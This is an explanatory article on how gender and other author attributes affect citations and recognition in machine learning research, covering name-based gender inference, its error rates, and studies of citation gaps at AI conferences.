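# Demographic effects on citation and recognition in machine learning research: evidence from studies of gender and other author attributes

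## How papers earn recognition in machine learning, and what counts as a demographic effect

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers earn recognition mainly through papers. Conferences select some papers, later authors cite them, and committees award prizes to a few. Employers and funders consider this record when deciding whom to hire or support. A demographic effect on recognition is a change in any of these outcomes caused by an author's gender, country, ethnicity or institution.

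Much of the research concerns gender, and women are a minority in the field. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), women made up about 28% of the leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. Among the 21 countries covered, the share was highest in Saudi Arabia (32.3%) and lowest in Japan (17.5%), and in almost every country it had stayed flat since 2010. The data exclude China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country, and combine inventors with authors. Counts from papers alone tend to be lower. Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, found that women were 22.2% of authors at the three main conferences on language processing between 1979 and 2021. The share at a single venue can vary widely between years. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that women were 21.8% of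 first authors at BRACIS, a Brazilian AI conference, in 2023 and 10.6% in 2025, with fewer than 150 papers in each year. Most paper-based figures also rely on guessing gender from first names, which introduces errors.

### One paper, two names

The possible effects are easier to separate with a thought experiment in which two worlds differ only in an author's first name. In one, Laura Schmidt publishes a paper. In the other, the same paper comes out on the same day from the same university under the name Martin Schmidt. Nobody in the field has heard of either author. Apart from luck, any difference in how the two copies fare must come from the name.

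Most machine learning papers begin as preprints, manuscripts that authors put online before peer review, usually on the free server arXiv. The authors' names appear under the title, so readers can react to a name like Laura or Martin from the first day. Many papers are never published anywhere else. Stanford HAI counted about as many AI publications in repositories such as arXiv (62,500) as in conference proceedings (62,000) in 2024, although some of those preprints will have since reached a conference or journal.

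Researchers usually submit the paper to a conference next, since conferences play the role in computer science that journals play in most other sciences. The best known in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their review is double-blind, so the conference does not reveal reviewers' and authors' identities to each other. For its main track, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to remove identifying details from the paper, the code and any links, and to refer to their own earlier work in the third person. Authors still enter their names in the submission form, and the conference uses their profiles to keep close colleagues from reviewing one another's work. Some organisers can therefore see who wrote each paper. The *Reviewer Guidelines* (2026) for ICANN, a conference on neural networks, state that the program chairs know the authors' identities.

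Blinding also doesn't always hide who wrote a paper. NeurIPS provides a separate format for preprints that includes the authors' names, so a named version can be on arXiv while reviewers read the anonymous one. A reviewer who follows arXiv or searches for the title may know the authors' names and infer their gender from them. How much this affects decisions has to be judged from the evidence on acceptance.

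An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, weighs the reviews and makes or recommends the decision on each paper. AISTATS's *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2026) ask chairs to draw on the reviews, the authors' reply, the discussion among reviewers and their own understanding of the paper. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers wrote that the area chairs' judgment "largely determines our program". They also introduced a trial step for 2026 in which the chair writes a short assessment before the authors reply, telling them which criticisms they have to answer, and revises it after the discussion. Two papers with the same scores can therefore receive different decisions, and a demographic effect could arise at this stage even if the reviewers did not know who wrote the papers.

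Conferences sort accepted papers into tiers. Most are posters, which the authors present beside a display in a large hall. A smaller number are labelled "spotlights", and very few are orals, which are talks to an audience. For NeurIPS 2025, Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals, so about one accepted paper in seventy got a talk. Selection for some of these honours begins while authors' names are still hidden from reviewers. Under AISTATS's *Reviewer Guidelines*, for example, reviewers are expected to recommend papers for talks and awards.

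Anonymity ends after acceptance, when authors put their names back on the paper and present it in person at the conference. NeurIPS (2025) included authors' names with paper titles in the fact sheet for that year's meeting. Everyone who later cites the paper, invites its author to speak or nominates it for a test-of-time award, a prize for papers with lasting influence, can see who wrote it.

### Why citation counts are so uneven

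Citations, the entries in later papers' reference lists, are the most common measure of a paper's influence because they are easy to count. They are hard to compare because a small number of papers collect so many of them. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. ICLR papers had a mean of 230 citations but a median of 35. At the language conference NAACL, the mean was 163 and the median 26. At NeurIPS, the 283 papers with a thousand citations or more made up 1.5% of the conference's papers and must have held at least 12% of its citations.

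One very highly cited paper can change a comparison of means without affecting the medians. For example, five papers with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 citations have a mean of 25 and a median of 20. If the last paper introduced a tool that the whole field adopted and collected 5,060 citations, the mean would rise to 1,025 and the median would stay at 20. If five men wrote these papers and five women wrote papers with the original counts, the men's mean would be 1,000 citations higher, but the medians would be equal. The mean reflects a group's total citations and the median reflects its typical paper, so a study that reports only one gives an incomplete comparison.

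Skew also means that one pair of copies would prove very little. Laura's copy might catch on and Martin's might not, just because an influential researcher happened to read hers. The thought experiment needs thousands of papers, each published under both kinds of name, for luck to average out.

Some of the skew comes from usefulness, as with the tool, and some comes from earlier citations. Researchers find papers in other papers' reference lists, so a paper with many citations is easier to find and gathers more. This is an example of the Matthew effect, in which people and papers that already have recognition gain more of it. The sociologist Robert Merton named the effect in 1968 after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In 1993 the historian Margaret Rossiter described a related pattern, the Matilda effect, in which women's scientific work gets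 less credit than it deserves, sometimes because the credit goes to a man. She named it after the American suffragist Matilda Joslyn Gage.

The Matthew and Matilda effects are easy to confuse in data. If readers favour established names and most established researchers are men, women will trail in citations even if no reader considers gender. This is a Matthew effect with a gendered result. The Matilda effect is narrower, and means that Laura's copy does worse than Martin's when both authors are unknown. The two effects can also compound. If Laura's copy has 9 citations after a few months and Martin's has 10, and both then grow in proportion to the citations they already have, hers will have 900 when his has 1,000. The gap grows from 1 citation to 100, although the ratio stays the same.

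### Homophily, confounders and mediators

Three more terms come up constantly in this research.

- **Homophily** is the tendency of authors to cite or work with people who share an attribute with them. Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship*, found it in co-authorship, where pairings of a man and a woman had recently run at only about 90% of the number that random pairing would give.
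- **A confounder** affects both the author attribute and the outcome, or goes along with the attribute without resulting from it, and so can produce a gap by itself. Publication year is a plain case, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and fewer of them have women in the main author positions.
- **A mediator** is a step through which the attribute affects the outcome. If area chairs accepted fewer papers by women of the same quality, and acceptance brings citations, then acceptance would be a mediator between gender and citations.

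The shift behind the publication-year example is large. Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, found that the share of papers with a woman as first or last author rose from 15% in 1990 to 33% in 2023. Studies tend to look at those two positions because the first author is usually the junior researcher who writes the paper and the last is the senior one who conceived or funded it, according to Zhang and colleagues' description of the custom in language processing.

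### Four claims that are often run together

The claim that women's papers get fewer citations can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In its simplest sense, a demographic effect is an **average gap**, the difference in mean or median citations between two groups with nothing held constant. Suppose every paper from 2015 has 100 citations and every paper from 2023 has 20, regardless of who wrote it. Men wrote ten papers, five in each year, and average 60 citations. Women also wrote ten, two in 2015 and eight in 2023, and average 36. The average gap of 24 citations is real, but it comes entirely from when the papers were published, so replacing Laura with Martin on any of them would not change its citation count.

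An **adjusted gap** is the gap that remains when a study compares papers that are alike in stated respects. In the example, the gap disappears when papers are compared within each year. With real papers, the size of the adjusted gap depends on what the study holds constant. When Nakajima and colleagues compared actual citations with random redraws, papers with women in both main positions received 10.1% fewer citations than expected. The shortfall was 6.3% when the redraws also matched the cited paper's country, topic and venue rank.

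Adjusting for more variables brings a study closer to the truth when those variables are confounders, but not when they are mediators. Suppose a paper collects 50 citations on average if a top conference accepts it and 10 if not, and a woman's name cuts the chance of acceptance from 30% to 20%. Martin's copy would then average 22 citations and Laura's 18. A study that compares only papers from the same venue would find no gap, because it holds constant the acceptance decision, where the harm occurred.

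Career stage is harder to classify as a confounder or a mediator. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly all the growth in computer science papers since 2010 to a larger number of authors, and finds that newcomers average fewer papers each when co-authors split the credit. If women are more common among newcomers than among veterans, career stage is a confounder, and a comparison that ignores it partly compares beginners with experienced researchers. But if women leave research earlier because their work gets less credit, career stage is also a mediator, and adjusting for it hides part of the effect being studied. No statistical routine can decide between these readings, so the researcher has to argue for one.

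The name swap would measure the **causal effect of the author's name**, the only one of the four quantities that it settles outright. The result depends on when the swap begins. A swap that starts with the preprint includes whatever happens in review, while one that starts after acceptance captures only the behaviour of later readers and would show no effect in the last example. Because the swap changes only what readers perceive, it doesn't capture the effects of Laura's own experience as a woman in the field, or of having colleagues who would cite her because they know her. A first name can also suggest age, class or nationality along with gender, so a careful version would use many pairs of names. To test for an effect of institution, one would keep the name the same and change the university printed beneath it.

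Something close to this experiment is possible in peer review. NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its own review process every year, though not necessarily on names. Researchers can't reassign the names on published papers, so they use adjusted gaps to study citations. An adjusted gap equals the full effect of the name only if the study controls for every confounder and no mediators, which is hard to do with a citation database.

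Calling any of these differences an **unfairness** is a judgment that requires a premise about what authors are owed. If Laura's copy reliably did worse than Martin's, most people would readily call that unfair, since the work is identical. Equal citations would be much weaker evidence of fairness, because they would show that readers treat a finished paper alike under either name, but not that Laura had the same chance of writing it. The thought experiment gives both authors the same text, so it leaves out earlier differences in funding, mentoring, computing time and introductions to good collaborators. It also leaves out any paper that a woman never wrote because her grant application failed.

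## Assigning gender, ethnicity and country to authors

To compare the citations of women and men, researchers first have to determine each author's gender. Papers rarely state it, and Scopus, OpenAlex and Web of Science, the large databases that index papers, have no verified record of it, as Wang, Cervantez and colleagues point out in *The Legibility Gap* (2026). Most studies therefore infer gender from first names. They usually infer ethnicity from names too, and take country from the affiliations listed on papers.

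### From a first name to a label

A program looks up the author's first name in a name list or an online service, which gives the share of people with that name who are women or men. If either share passes a threshold, often 90% or 95%, the program assigns the author that gender. For example, the free tool NonQuamGender lists "Sally" as 98.4% female, so every author named Sally would count as a woman under either threshold. Most studies drop the authors who remain unclassified.

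Some errors arise before a name is looked up. About 23% of the authors in SciSciNet, a database of scientists that Wang and colleagues used, appear with initials only. Korean first names often have two parts, so a program that takes the first word of "Gil Dong Hong" looks up "Gil" instead of "Gil Dong". The gender associated with a name can also depend on the country. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) therefore combines the first name with the author's country of affiliation. But authors may work outside the country their name comes from, so an Italian man called Andrea at an American university could be labeled a woman. *Quantifying gender imbalance in East Asian academia* (Nakajima, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared labels made with and without the country. Adding the country made labels more accurate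 for authors in China and Japan but less accurate for authors outside East Asia.

*Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (Mohammad, 2020) introduced the best-known rule in AI research. It counts a first name as female or male if at least 95% of the people with that name are of that gender, according to US Social Security records of newborns or a list of 9.3 million authors in PubMed, a database of medical research. Mohammad tested each source against a curated list of 11,932 language-processing researchers. Precision, the share of assigned labels that matched the list, was about 98% for both. Recall, the share of listed researchers who got the right label, was 70% with the Social Security names and 81% with the PubMed names. Using all three sources, he could classify 76% of 37,733 authors. The precision figure may be too high, because the researchers who compiled the curated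 list had also relied partly on lists of baby names.

A single threshold works badly when names indicate gender much less reliably in some countries than in others. Nakajima and colleagues first looked names up in Gender API, a commercial service, and accepted any label with a score of at least 90%. To check the labels, they searched for profiles and photos of the 25 most prolific authors with each label, in four regions and four periods. In China, at least 95% of the "male" labels were right in every period, but only 48% of the "female" labels were right in one period. The team tightened the rules until at least 90% of the labels were right in every region and period. For authors in China who first published between 2001 and 2010, this meant requiring a score of 99% and at least 50 recorded people with the name.

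| Where authors worked | "Female" labels that were right, plain lookup | "Female" labels that were right, adjusted rules | Share of all authors labelled, adjusted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 48–74% | 92–96% | 5.0% |
| Japan | 48–92% | 91–96% | 60.2% |
| South Korea | 75–100% | 92–100% | 43.7% |
| Other countries | 92–100% | 92–100% | 54.1% |

The ranges cover the four periods. Each figure is based on at most 25 authors, so one mistake changes it by at least four percentage points. The team also chose its rules using the same checks it reports, so accuracy could be lower among ordinary authors. The later study of computer science by Nakajima and colleagues reuses these rules and could assign both a gender and a country to 1,257,016 of 2,430,109 authors, or 52%.

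Looking people up one by one is slower but depends less on their names. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, hired seven undergraduates to go through the web pages of 5,670 computer science faculty in the United States. The students recorded any pronouns in each person's own biography and the gender they perceived from a photo. When two students coded the same person, they agreed on gender in 282 of 283 cases. For the final labels, the researchers used NonQuamGender where it was confident, with a stricter threshold for East Asian names, and the photos for everyone else. Of 811 faculty who reported their own gender in a survey, 98% had received the right label, although the team had tuned its thresholds on the same survey. The method mislabelled all 15 non-binary respondents and two men, but no women.

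Language models haven't solved the problem of assigning gender to names. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several tools on 10,000 romanized Chinese first names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Genderize.io, a widely used lookup service, labelled 79% of the names and picked the more common gender for 70% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 8%, but picked the more common gender for 85% of those. Both tools scored 85.4% on the 735 names they both labelled, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from leaving the harder names unlabelled. Even a tool that always picked the more common gender would be right for only about 80% of the people with these names.

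In the same study's sample of 300 political scientists, mostly with Western names, every tool was right for at least 97% of the authors it labelled. A tool that does well on one population may be less accurate on another. NamSor, a paid service, had an error rate of about 2% in an earlier comparison. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026) used it and found that its labels matched a hand-compiled list for only 337 of 384 authors, or 88%.

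### Who drops out

Chinese names usually indicate gender through their characters, and Roman spelling removes this information. The character for "beautiful", common in women's names, and the one for "strength", common in men's, both become "Li". Wang and colleagues ran gender-guesser, a tool based on a hand-checked name list, on the names of 4.5 million scientists. It assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but to only about 10% of Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian ones. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) excludes every author with one of the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames instead of inferring their gender.

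*Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied Mohammad's 95% rule to 78,066 AI researchers with at least 100 citations on Google Scholar. It identified 7,036 women and 32,074 men, and left the other half unclassified. Women were 18% of the classified group, but their share of the rest is unknown. If it were between 10% and 30%, women would make up between 14% and 24% of the whole dataset. The unclassified researchers were more often East Asian or Indian, slightly younger and less cited.

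One common check is to raise the threshold for assigning gender and see whether the results change. In *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026), raising it from 90% to 99% cut the share of scientists with a gender label from 75% to 62%, but women's share of labelled scientists stayed close to 21%. This suggests that borderline names have little effect on the result, but it doesn't show that the quarter of scientists left unlabelled even at 90% resemble the rest. The same study had 300 scientists checked by hand, and the gender of 41 remained unresolved.

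Excluding people from a comparison biases it if the reason for excluding them is related to the outcome. Pipal and colleagues measured this bias among North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's race labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. Excluding the voters Haiku did not label, who included many older Black people, accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years. A citation study faces the same risk if, for example, women whose names can't be classified are cited less than women whose names can.

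### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Suppose that 180 of 1,000 authors are women, that men average 50 citations and women 40, and that a tool mislabels 5% of each group. It labels 171 women and 41 men as female, so only 81% of the "female" labels are right. It labels 779 men and 9 women as male, so 99% of the "male" labels are right. The "female" labels are less accurate because there are many more men than women to mislabel. The "female" group averages 41.9 citations and the "male" group 49.9, so a true gap of 10 citations shrinks to about 8. The tool also overestimates the share of women, at 21% instead of 18%.

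Errors of this kind pull a gap towards zero as long as they are unrelated to citations. Errors that vary with country can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two countries have 1,000 authors each, 200 of them women. Men and women both average 50 citations in the first country and 20 in the second. The tool labels everyone in the first country correctly, but in the second it labels 200 of the 800 men as women, so half of the "female" labels there are wrong, much as with the plain lookup in China. Across both countries, the "female" group averages 30 citations and the "male" group about 37, a gap caused entirely by the tool's errors.

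The opposite error can hide a real gap. Suppose women in both countries do receive 6 fewer citations than men, and the tool labels half of the second country's women as men but makes no other mistakes. The "female" group then averages 34.0 citations and the "male" group 33.8, because most of the correctly labelled women are from the first country, where everyone is cited more. Comparing authors within each country removes the false gap in the first example and reveals most of the real one in the second. A study that pools countries needs to report accuracy and coverage for each of them, because either problem can occur even when overall accuracy is 95%.

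### Perceived and self-identified gender

Whether a gender label is wrong depends on the research question. Perceived gender, the gender a reader or program would infer from a name, is what matters for the swap between Laura and Martin Schmidt. If strangers cite a man named Laura less because they take him for a woman, a study of readers' behaviour should group him with the other Lauras. Self-identified gender matters for questions about authors' own lives, such as whether women get less mentoring or leave research earlier, so labelling him a woman would be an error in a study of those questions.

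*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) criticises name-based studies for confusing the name with the person. It places first names on a scale of "genderedness" instead of classifying them as male or female. This suits the question of how readers perceive an author's gender, although a database of name frequencies only approximates what a particular reader would think, and a reader who has met the author doesn't need the name to judge.

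The distinction changes how a study should handle Romanised Chinese names. In one experiment in *The Legibility Gap*, Wang and colleagues asked people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to choose scholars for an advertising campaign. Before the last choice, some participants learned what share of their earlier picks were women. Learning this raised the chance of picking a Western woman from 7.8% to 21.4% but had no clear effect for Eastern women, even among the Chinese and South Korean participants. Many readers apparently can't recognise these names as women's either. "No visible gender" may therefore be the correct label in a study of readers' reactions, but the same names are missing data in a study of women's careers.

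Almost every method fails to identify non-binary authors. Name tools return only "female" or "male", and every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary scholars in a survey by Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), described by Pipal and colleagues. Barnes and colleagues' students had marked three of the 15 non-binary respondents as non-binary, but the name tool ran first and its labels overrode theirs. Transgender women and men may get the right label if they publish under a name that fits their gender, as Mohammad notes they often do, but studies can't distinguish them from other women and men, and so can't measure any gap specific to them. Someone who changes their name mid-career may also appear in a database as two authors with different genders.

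Critics object that assigning someone the wrong gender can hurt them, and that even an accurate tool for detecting social categories can help people discriminate. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) adds that nobody can know the error rate in a new population without asking the people in it, so results without self-reported data "should not be taken seriously". It cites error rates ranging from 4.6% to 86% across tools, and up to 100% for some subgroups.

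Mohammad replies that he publishes only totals for large groups and doesn't try to establish any individual's gender, and that a field can't address a disparity it hasn't measured. Reporting totals protects individuals but doesn't resolve the objection about validity, because systematic errors don't average out. Ding and colleagues refused on ethical grounds to use photos or trained classifiers, though matching names against lists is also a form of inference. Asking authors directly is better in principle, but only 15% of the faculty surveyed by Barnes and colleagues replied, and nobody can survey everyone who published in 1990. A sensible compromise is to survey a sample and use the answers to estimate the errors in the full dataset, separately for each region.

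The errors can also affect who gets cited. Some authors now include a citation diversity statement, which reports the estimated gender balance of their reference list. Wang and colleagues compared 216 papers that had these statements with 432 similar papers that didn't. The papers with statements cited a higher share of recognisably female names, but a correspondingly lower share of names with no recognisable gender, many of them East Asian. The comparison can't establish that the statements caused the difference.

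### Ethnicity and country

Ethnicity tools also start from names. Ethnea, for example, searches a large bibliographic database for other authors with the same name, checks where they work and returns the most likely group, such as Chinese, Hispanic or Arab. Barnes and colleagues combined Ethnea with two similar tools and photos, a method that matched the self-reported race of 92% of 797 faculty. It was right for over 90% of White, Indian and East Asian respondents but did worse for Black and Middle Eastern respondents, whom it often labelled White. Photos are less reliable for race than for gender, since two students agreed on race in only 89% of cases.

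Thresholds work particularly badly for Black authors in the United States. Many have surnames that are also common among White Americans, who are far more numerous, so thresholds classify them as White or leave them unclassified. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) shows that fixed thresholds therefore overstate the share of White authors and understate the share of Black authors. One tool that used only surnames labelled 82% of the Black voters in Pipal and colleagues' data as White.

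Such errors had a large effect on comparisons between groups. In the voter sample, 73% of Black and 20% of White people were registered Democrats, and every tool's labels understated this gap by 36% to 65%. A statistical method called BIRDiE, which uses each person's probability of belonging to each group and takes the outcome into account, came within 3 percentage points of the truth. Pipal and colleagues know of no validated equivalent for gender or for names outside the United States, so studies of citations by gender can't yet make the same correction.

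Country looks easier to assign, because most papers print the authors' affiliations. Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, wrote a program that searched the top of each language-processing paper for the names of countries and universities. It was exactly right for 845 of the 1,000 papers the team checked by hand. In most of the errors, the program missed one of several countries or found none. About a fifth of the full collection of roughly 70,000 papers ended up with no country. If the list of universities was less complete for some countries, those countries would have lost more papers.

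An affiliation also doesn't show where an author comes from. A researcher who grew up in Wuhan and works in Toronto counts as Canadian. To separate local from foreign researchers in East Asia, Nakajima and colleagues ran names through Nationalize.io, a service that guesses nationality, but in China they could classify only 37% of the authors whose gender they had inferred.

Papers with authors in several countries need a further rule. For computer science, Nakajima and colleagues assigned each author the country that appeared most often in their affiliations, and kept a paper only if its first and last authors shared a country. Their estimates of citation gaps therefore exclude, for example, papers with a first author assigned to China and a last author assigned to the United States.

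## The average citation gap between women and men in AI research

On average, AI papers with a female first author receive fewer citations than papers with a male first author. Most direct measurements of this gap date from 2020 to 2023. They rely at least partly on names to infer gender, and most control for few other factors.

### Language-processing papers, 1965 to 2016

The most detailed count comes from language processing. Mohammad matched 26,949 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, to their citation counts on Google Scholar. He used papers published between 1965 and 2016, so that even the newest had at least two and a half years to collect citations. Papers with a female first author averaged 37.6 citations, 25% fewer than the 50.4 for papers with a male first author. The medians were much closer, at 11 and 13. The citation counts came from the profiles of authors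 with at least three papers in the archive. This left out about a quarter of its papers, so the results may be less representative of people who published there only once or twice.

Papers by women from 1965 to 1989 averaged markedly more citations than those by men. Men took the lead in the 1990s, and the gap narrowed in the 2000s and again in 2010–2016. Newer papers had fewer citations when Mohammad counted, which by itself makes the gap smaller. The newest were still gathering citations, so their gap may have widened since.

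Mohammad then checked whether experience or research area could explain the gap. He measured experience by "academic age", counted from an author's first paper in the archive. Women averaged fewer citations at every academic age, with the widest gap in the fourth year and the narrowest in the seventh. To compare research areas, he grouped papers by the 66 most common two-word phrases in their titles, such as "machine translation". Men averaged more citations in 54 of the 66 groups. The exceptions included "sentiment analysis", "information extraction" and "language model".

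These checks hold experience and area constant one at a time, and a gap can remain in both even if it would disappear when they are held constant together. For example, a paper might get 10 citations if a newcomer writes it in a quiet area, 50 if an experienced researcher writes it in a popular area, and 30 in the two mixed cases, regardless of the author's gender. If women wrote three papers as newcomers in the quiet area and one in each of the other situations, while men wrote three as experienced researchers in the popular area and one in each of the others, men would average 5 more citations in each area and at each level of experience. There would be no gap between women and men with the same experience in the same area. In the real data, women's share of first-author papers hardly changed with experience (30% in the first year, 27% in the sixth and 29% in the eighth), so this combination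 of experience and area probably explains little of the gap.

The result for research areas is also weaker than it looks. The groups overlap, since a paper on "multi-document summarization" counts under both "multi document" and "document summarization", and "neural network" and "neural networks" are separate groups. Citations are also skewed, so a few papers can strongly affect a group's average. Men wrote about 71% of the papers whose first author Mohammad could classify. If one hugely cited paper decided the average in each group, and every paper was equally likely to be that one, men would lead in about 47 of the 66 groups simply because they wrote more papers. They actually led in 54, which is closer to 47 than to the 33 expected from an even split.

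### AI scholars and their papers

Ding and colleagues studied AI as a whole, using a random sample of about 91,000 papers by researchers with AI-related tags on their Google Scholar profiles. Papers with a female first author averaged 33 citations, against 42 for those with a male first author. The gap was similar for last authors (32 against 42) and wider between papers with mostly female and mostly male authors (29 against 42). The team reports no medians for papers, and the sample includes these researchers' work outside AI, on subjects as distant as dengue fever.

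Among the top 5% of papers, those with more than 113 citations, papers with mostly male authors outnumbered papers with mostly female authors by eight to one. Most of that ratio reflects how few women are in the field. Women were first authors of 21.7% of the papers whose first author's gender was classified, and of 18.6% of those in the top 5%. A paper with a woman as first author was therefore about a sixth less likely to reach the top 5% than a paper with a man as first author.

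The team also compared the total citations of 78,066 scholars. Women had a median of 414 citations and a mean of 1,762, compared with a median of 475 and a mean of 2,130 for all scholars. The most-cited woman had 209,549 citations, and the most-cited scholar overall had 533,757. Some of the difference in total citations arises because women published fewer papers, averaging 60 compared with 67 for all scholars.

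The comparison includes only people with at least 100 citations. If women's totals are generally lower, more women fall below that cut-off, and those who remain are unusually well cited. The main tables also compare women with everyone in the dataset, including the women themselves and the half of scholars whose gender the team couldn't infer. The appendix lists men separately, and they averaged 2,694 citations, 53% more than women. The gap is much smaller in the main tables because the unclassified scholars, who averaged only about 1,700 citations, lower the overall average.

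This also changes how to read one of the paper's main findings, that the citation difference doesn't hold for every career-age group. That finding is based on medians for women and for everyone, but the means for men show a different pattern.

| Years since first paper | Women, mean | Men, mean | Women, median | Everyone, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 317 | 386 | 188 | 200 |
| 6–10 | 591 | 736 | 248 | 275 |
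| 11–15 | 1,142 | 1,398 | 349 | 418 |
| 16–20 | 1,788 | 2,317 | 698 | 724 |
| 21–25 | 3,484 | 3,801 | 1,215 | 1,209 |
| 26 or more | 5,354 | 8,218 | 1,961 | 2,090 |

The means cover all citations to date. The medians count citations up to the last year of each span, except in the final row, where they run to 2022. Men had a higher mean than women in every group. Among scholars who started 21 to 25 years ago, women's median was slightly above the median for all scholars, and their mean was above the overall mean of 3,336. Ding and colleagues don't give medians for men, so it is unclear whether the typical man had more citations than the typical woman.

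### Why the means differ more than the medians

A few very highly cited papers raise a group's mean citation count but not its median. If two groups differ much more in their means than in their medians, they probably differ mainly among their most-cited papers. Mohammad applied this reasoning to his own figures and inferred that men had markedly more very heavily cited papers.

However, comparing the gap of 12.8 citations in the means with the gap of 2 in the medians exaggerates how much of the difference comes from highly cited papers, because the medians are small numbers. In relative terms, women's median was 15% lower than men's, and their mean was 25% lower. If every paper by a woman had 15% fewer citations than a counterpart by a man, the women's mean would be about 42.6, but it was 37.6. An equal percentage shortfall at every level would therefore account for about 8 of the 12.8 citations,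 and a larger shortfall among the most cited papers would account for the other 5. This split is rough, since changing either median by one citation would alter it considerably.

Ding and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Women had 8% fewer citations than scholars overall at the 25th percentile, 13% fewer at the median and 75th percentile, and 17% fewer on average. The gap was larger for their most-cited papers. Among scholars who began publishing after 2012, women averaged 6% fewer citations per paper than the overall group, but 14% fewer on their most-cited paper. For the earlier generation, the differences were 6% and 20%. Part of this larger gap is expected, because women published fewer papers per year and so had fewer chances to write a highly cited one.

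The gap therefore matters more when an employer or prize committee looks only for highly cited papers than when it compares typical papers, where the difference between women and men is modest.

Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2021), in *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem*, studied 39,679 publications from 2000 to 2019 that mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or deep learning. They plotted citations for women and men, and the two sets of curves look almost the same. They report averages only for the 5% of authors who most often form a bridge between other researchers in the co-authorship network. In this group, 1,523 women averaged 20.6 citations and 4,197 men averaged 28.2.

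The men in this well-connected group had also been publishing for longer than the women, 6.1 years compared with 4.9. But the pattern was similar when the team divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so the age of the papers alone doesn't explain the difference. The result can't be generalized to all AI authors, because people become well connected partly by publishing a lot and working with many others.

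A follow-up by the same three researchers, using nearly the same data, found a similar contrast in numbers of collaborators. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) reported that the median woman and the median man had equally many collaborators, relative to the best-connected author. The men's mean was higher because a few authors, more of them men than women, have very many collaborators.

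### A reversal at ICLR 2020

The gap can change direction depending on which author a study examines. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, inferring gender from pronouns on authors' web pages where possible and from names otherwise. Over their whole careers, male last authors averaged 44 citations per publication and female last authors averaged 33. Senior men may have had more time to collect citations, so the team also compared the 2020 papers alone.

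| ICLR 2020 papers | Women, mean citations | Men, mean citations |
|---|---|---|
| By gender of last author | 4.16 | 4.73 |
| By gender of first author | 6.2 | 4.4 |

Tran and colleagues found that men received slightly more citations on average among last authors, but women led by a wider margin among first authors. Their abstract mentions that women received fewer citations per paper but omits the first-author result.

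Both results are uncertain. Most of these papers had been public for a year or less, and the team reports no medians or significance tests for citations. Only about 270 papers had a female first author, so the women's lead among first authors amounts to roughly 490 citations in total, and two or three papers that were heavily cited early could account for all of them. The men's lead among last authors is even less certain, since about 140 more citations to papers with female last authors would erase it.

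The two results can also come from the same papers. Only 13% of female first authors had a female last author. A highly cited paper with a junior woman as first author and a senior man as last author raises both the women's average among first authors and the men's average among last authors. Comparing only one author position counts that paper toward only one gender's average.

### Counts from 2026

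Researchers still rely on the older data. For example, *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) uses Mohammad's 2020 work for its estimate that 29% of authors in natural language processing are women.

A newer study of natural language processing papers, by Zhang and colleagues, runs to 2021. Among 14,004 papers with more than one author, those by all-female teams averaged fewer citations than those by all-male or mixed teams, both two and five years after publication. The study reports these averages only in graphs, and they fluctuate from year to year because only 373 papers had all-female teams. Mixed teams, which wrote just over half of the papers, have done better in recent years.

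The researchers also concluded from a statistical model that teams receive the most citations when one gender makes up 5% to 15% of the authors. A team needs at least seven members for one person to make up 15% or less of it, but most teams had two to four, so this mix is rare. The finding may also partly reflect the advantages of large groups, since the model adjusts for size only by separating teams of six or more from smaller ones. The model treats one woman among nine men the same as one man among nine women, so it can show whether mixed teams receive more citations, but not whether women receive fewer than men.

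Nakajima and colleagues compiled a much larger dataset for computer science as a whole. It includes 298,063 papers with men as both first and last author and 21,672 with women in both positions, counting a sole author as both first and last. The main results compare each group's citations with an expected number rather than with the other group's average.

Across research in general, the direction of the gap depends on the field. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) compared UK papers by the gender of their first author. Men had slightly higher normalised citation impact in more subject areas than women did. They tended to lead in health, the life sciences and much of science and engineering, while women led in several social sciences and humanities. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry*, by Sainte-Marie and Larivière, examined US papers from 2010 to 2019 and found that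 only authors with clearly masculine first names had a larger share of citations than of papers. Authors with feminine, neutral or mildly masculine names had a smaller share of citations than of papers. For most author positions, the pattern was weakest in the physical sciences.

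## Measuring under-citation against an expected number of citations

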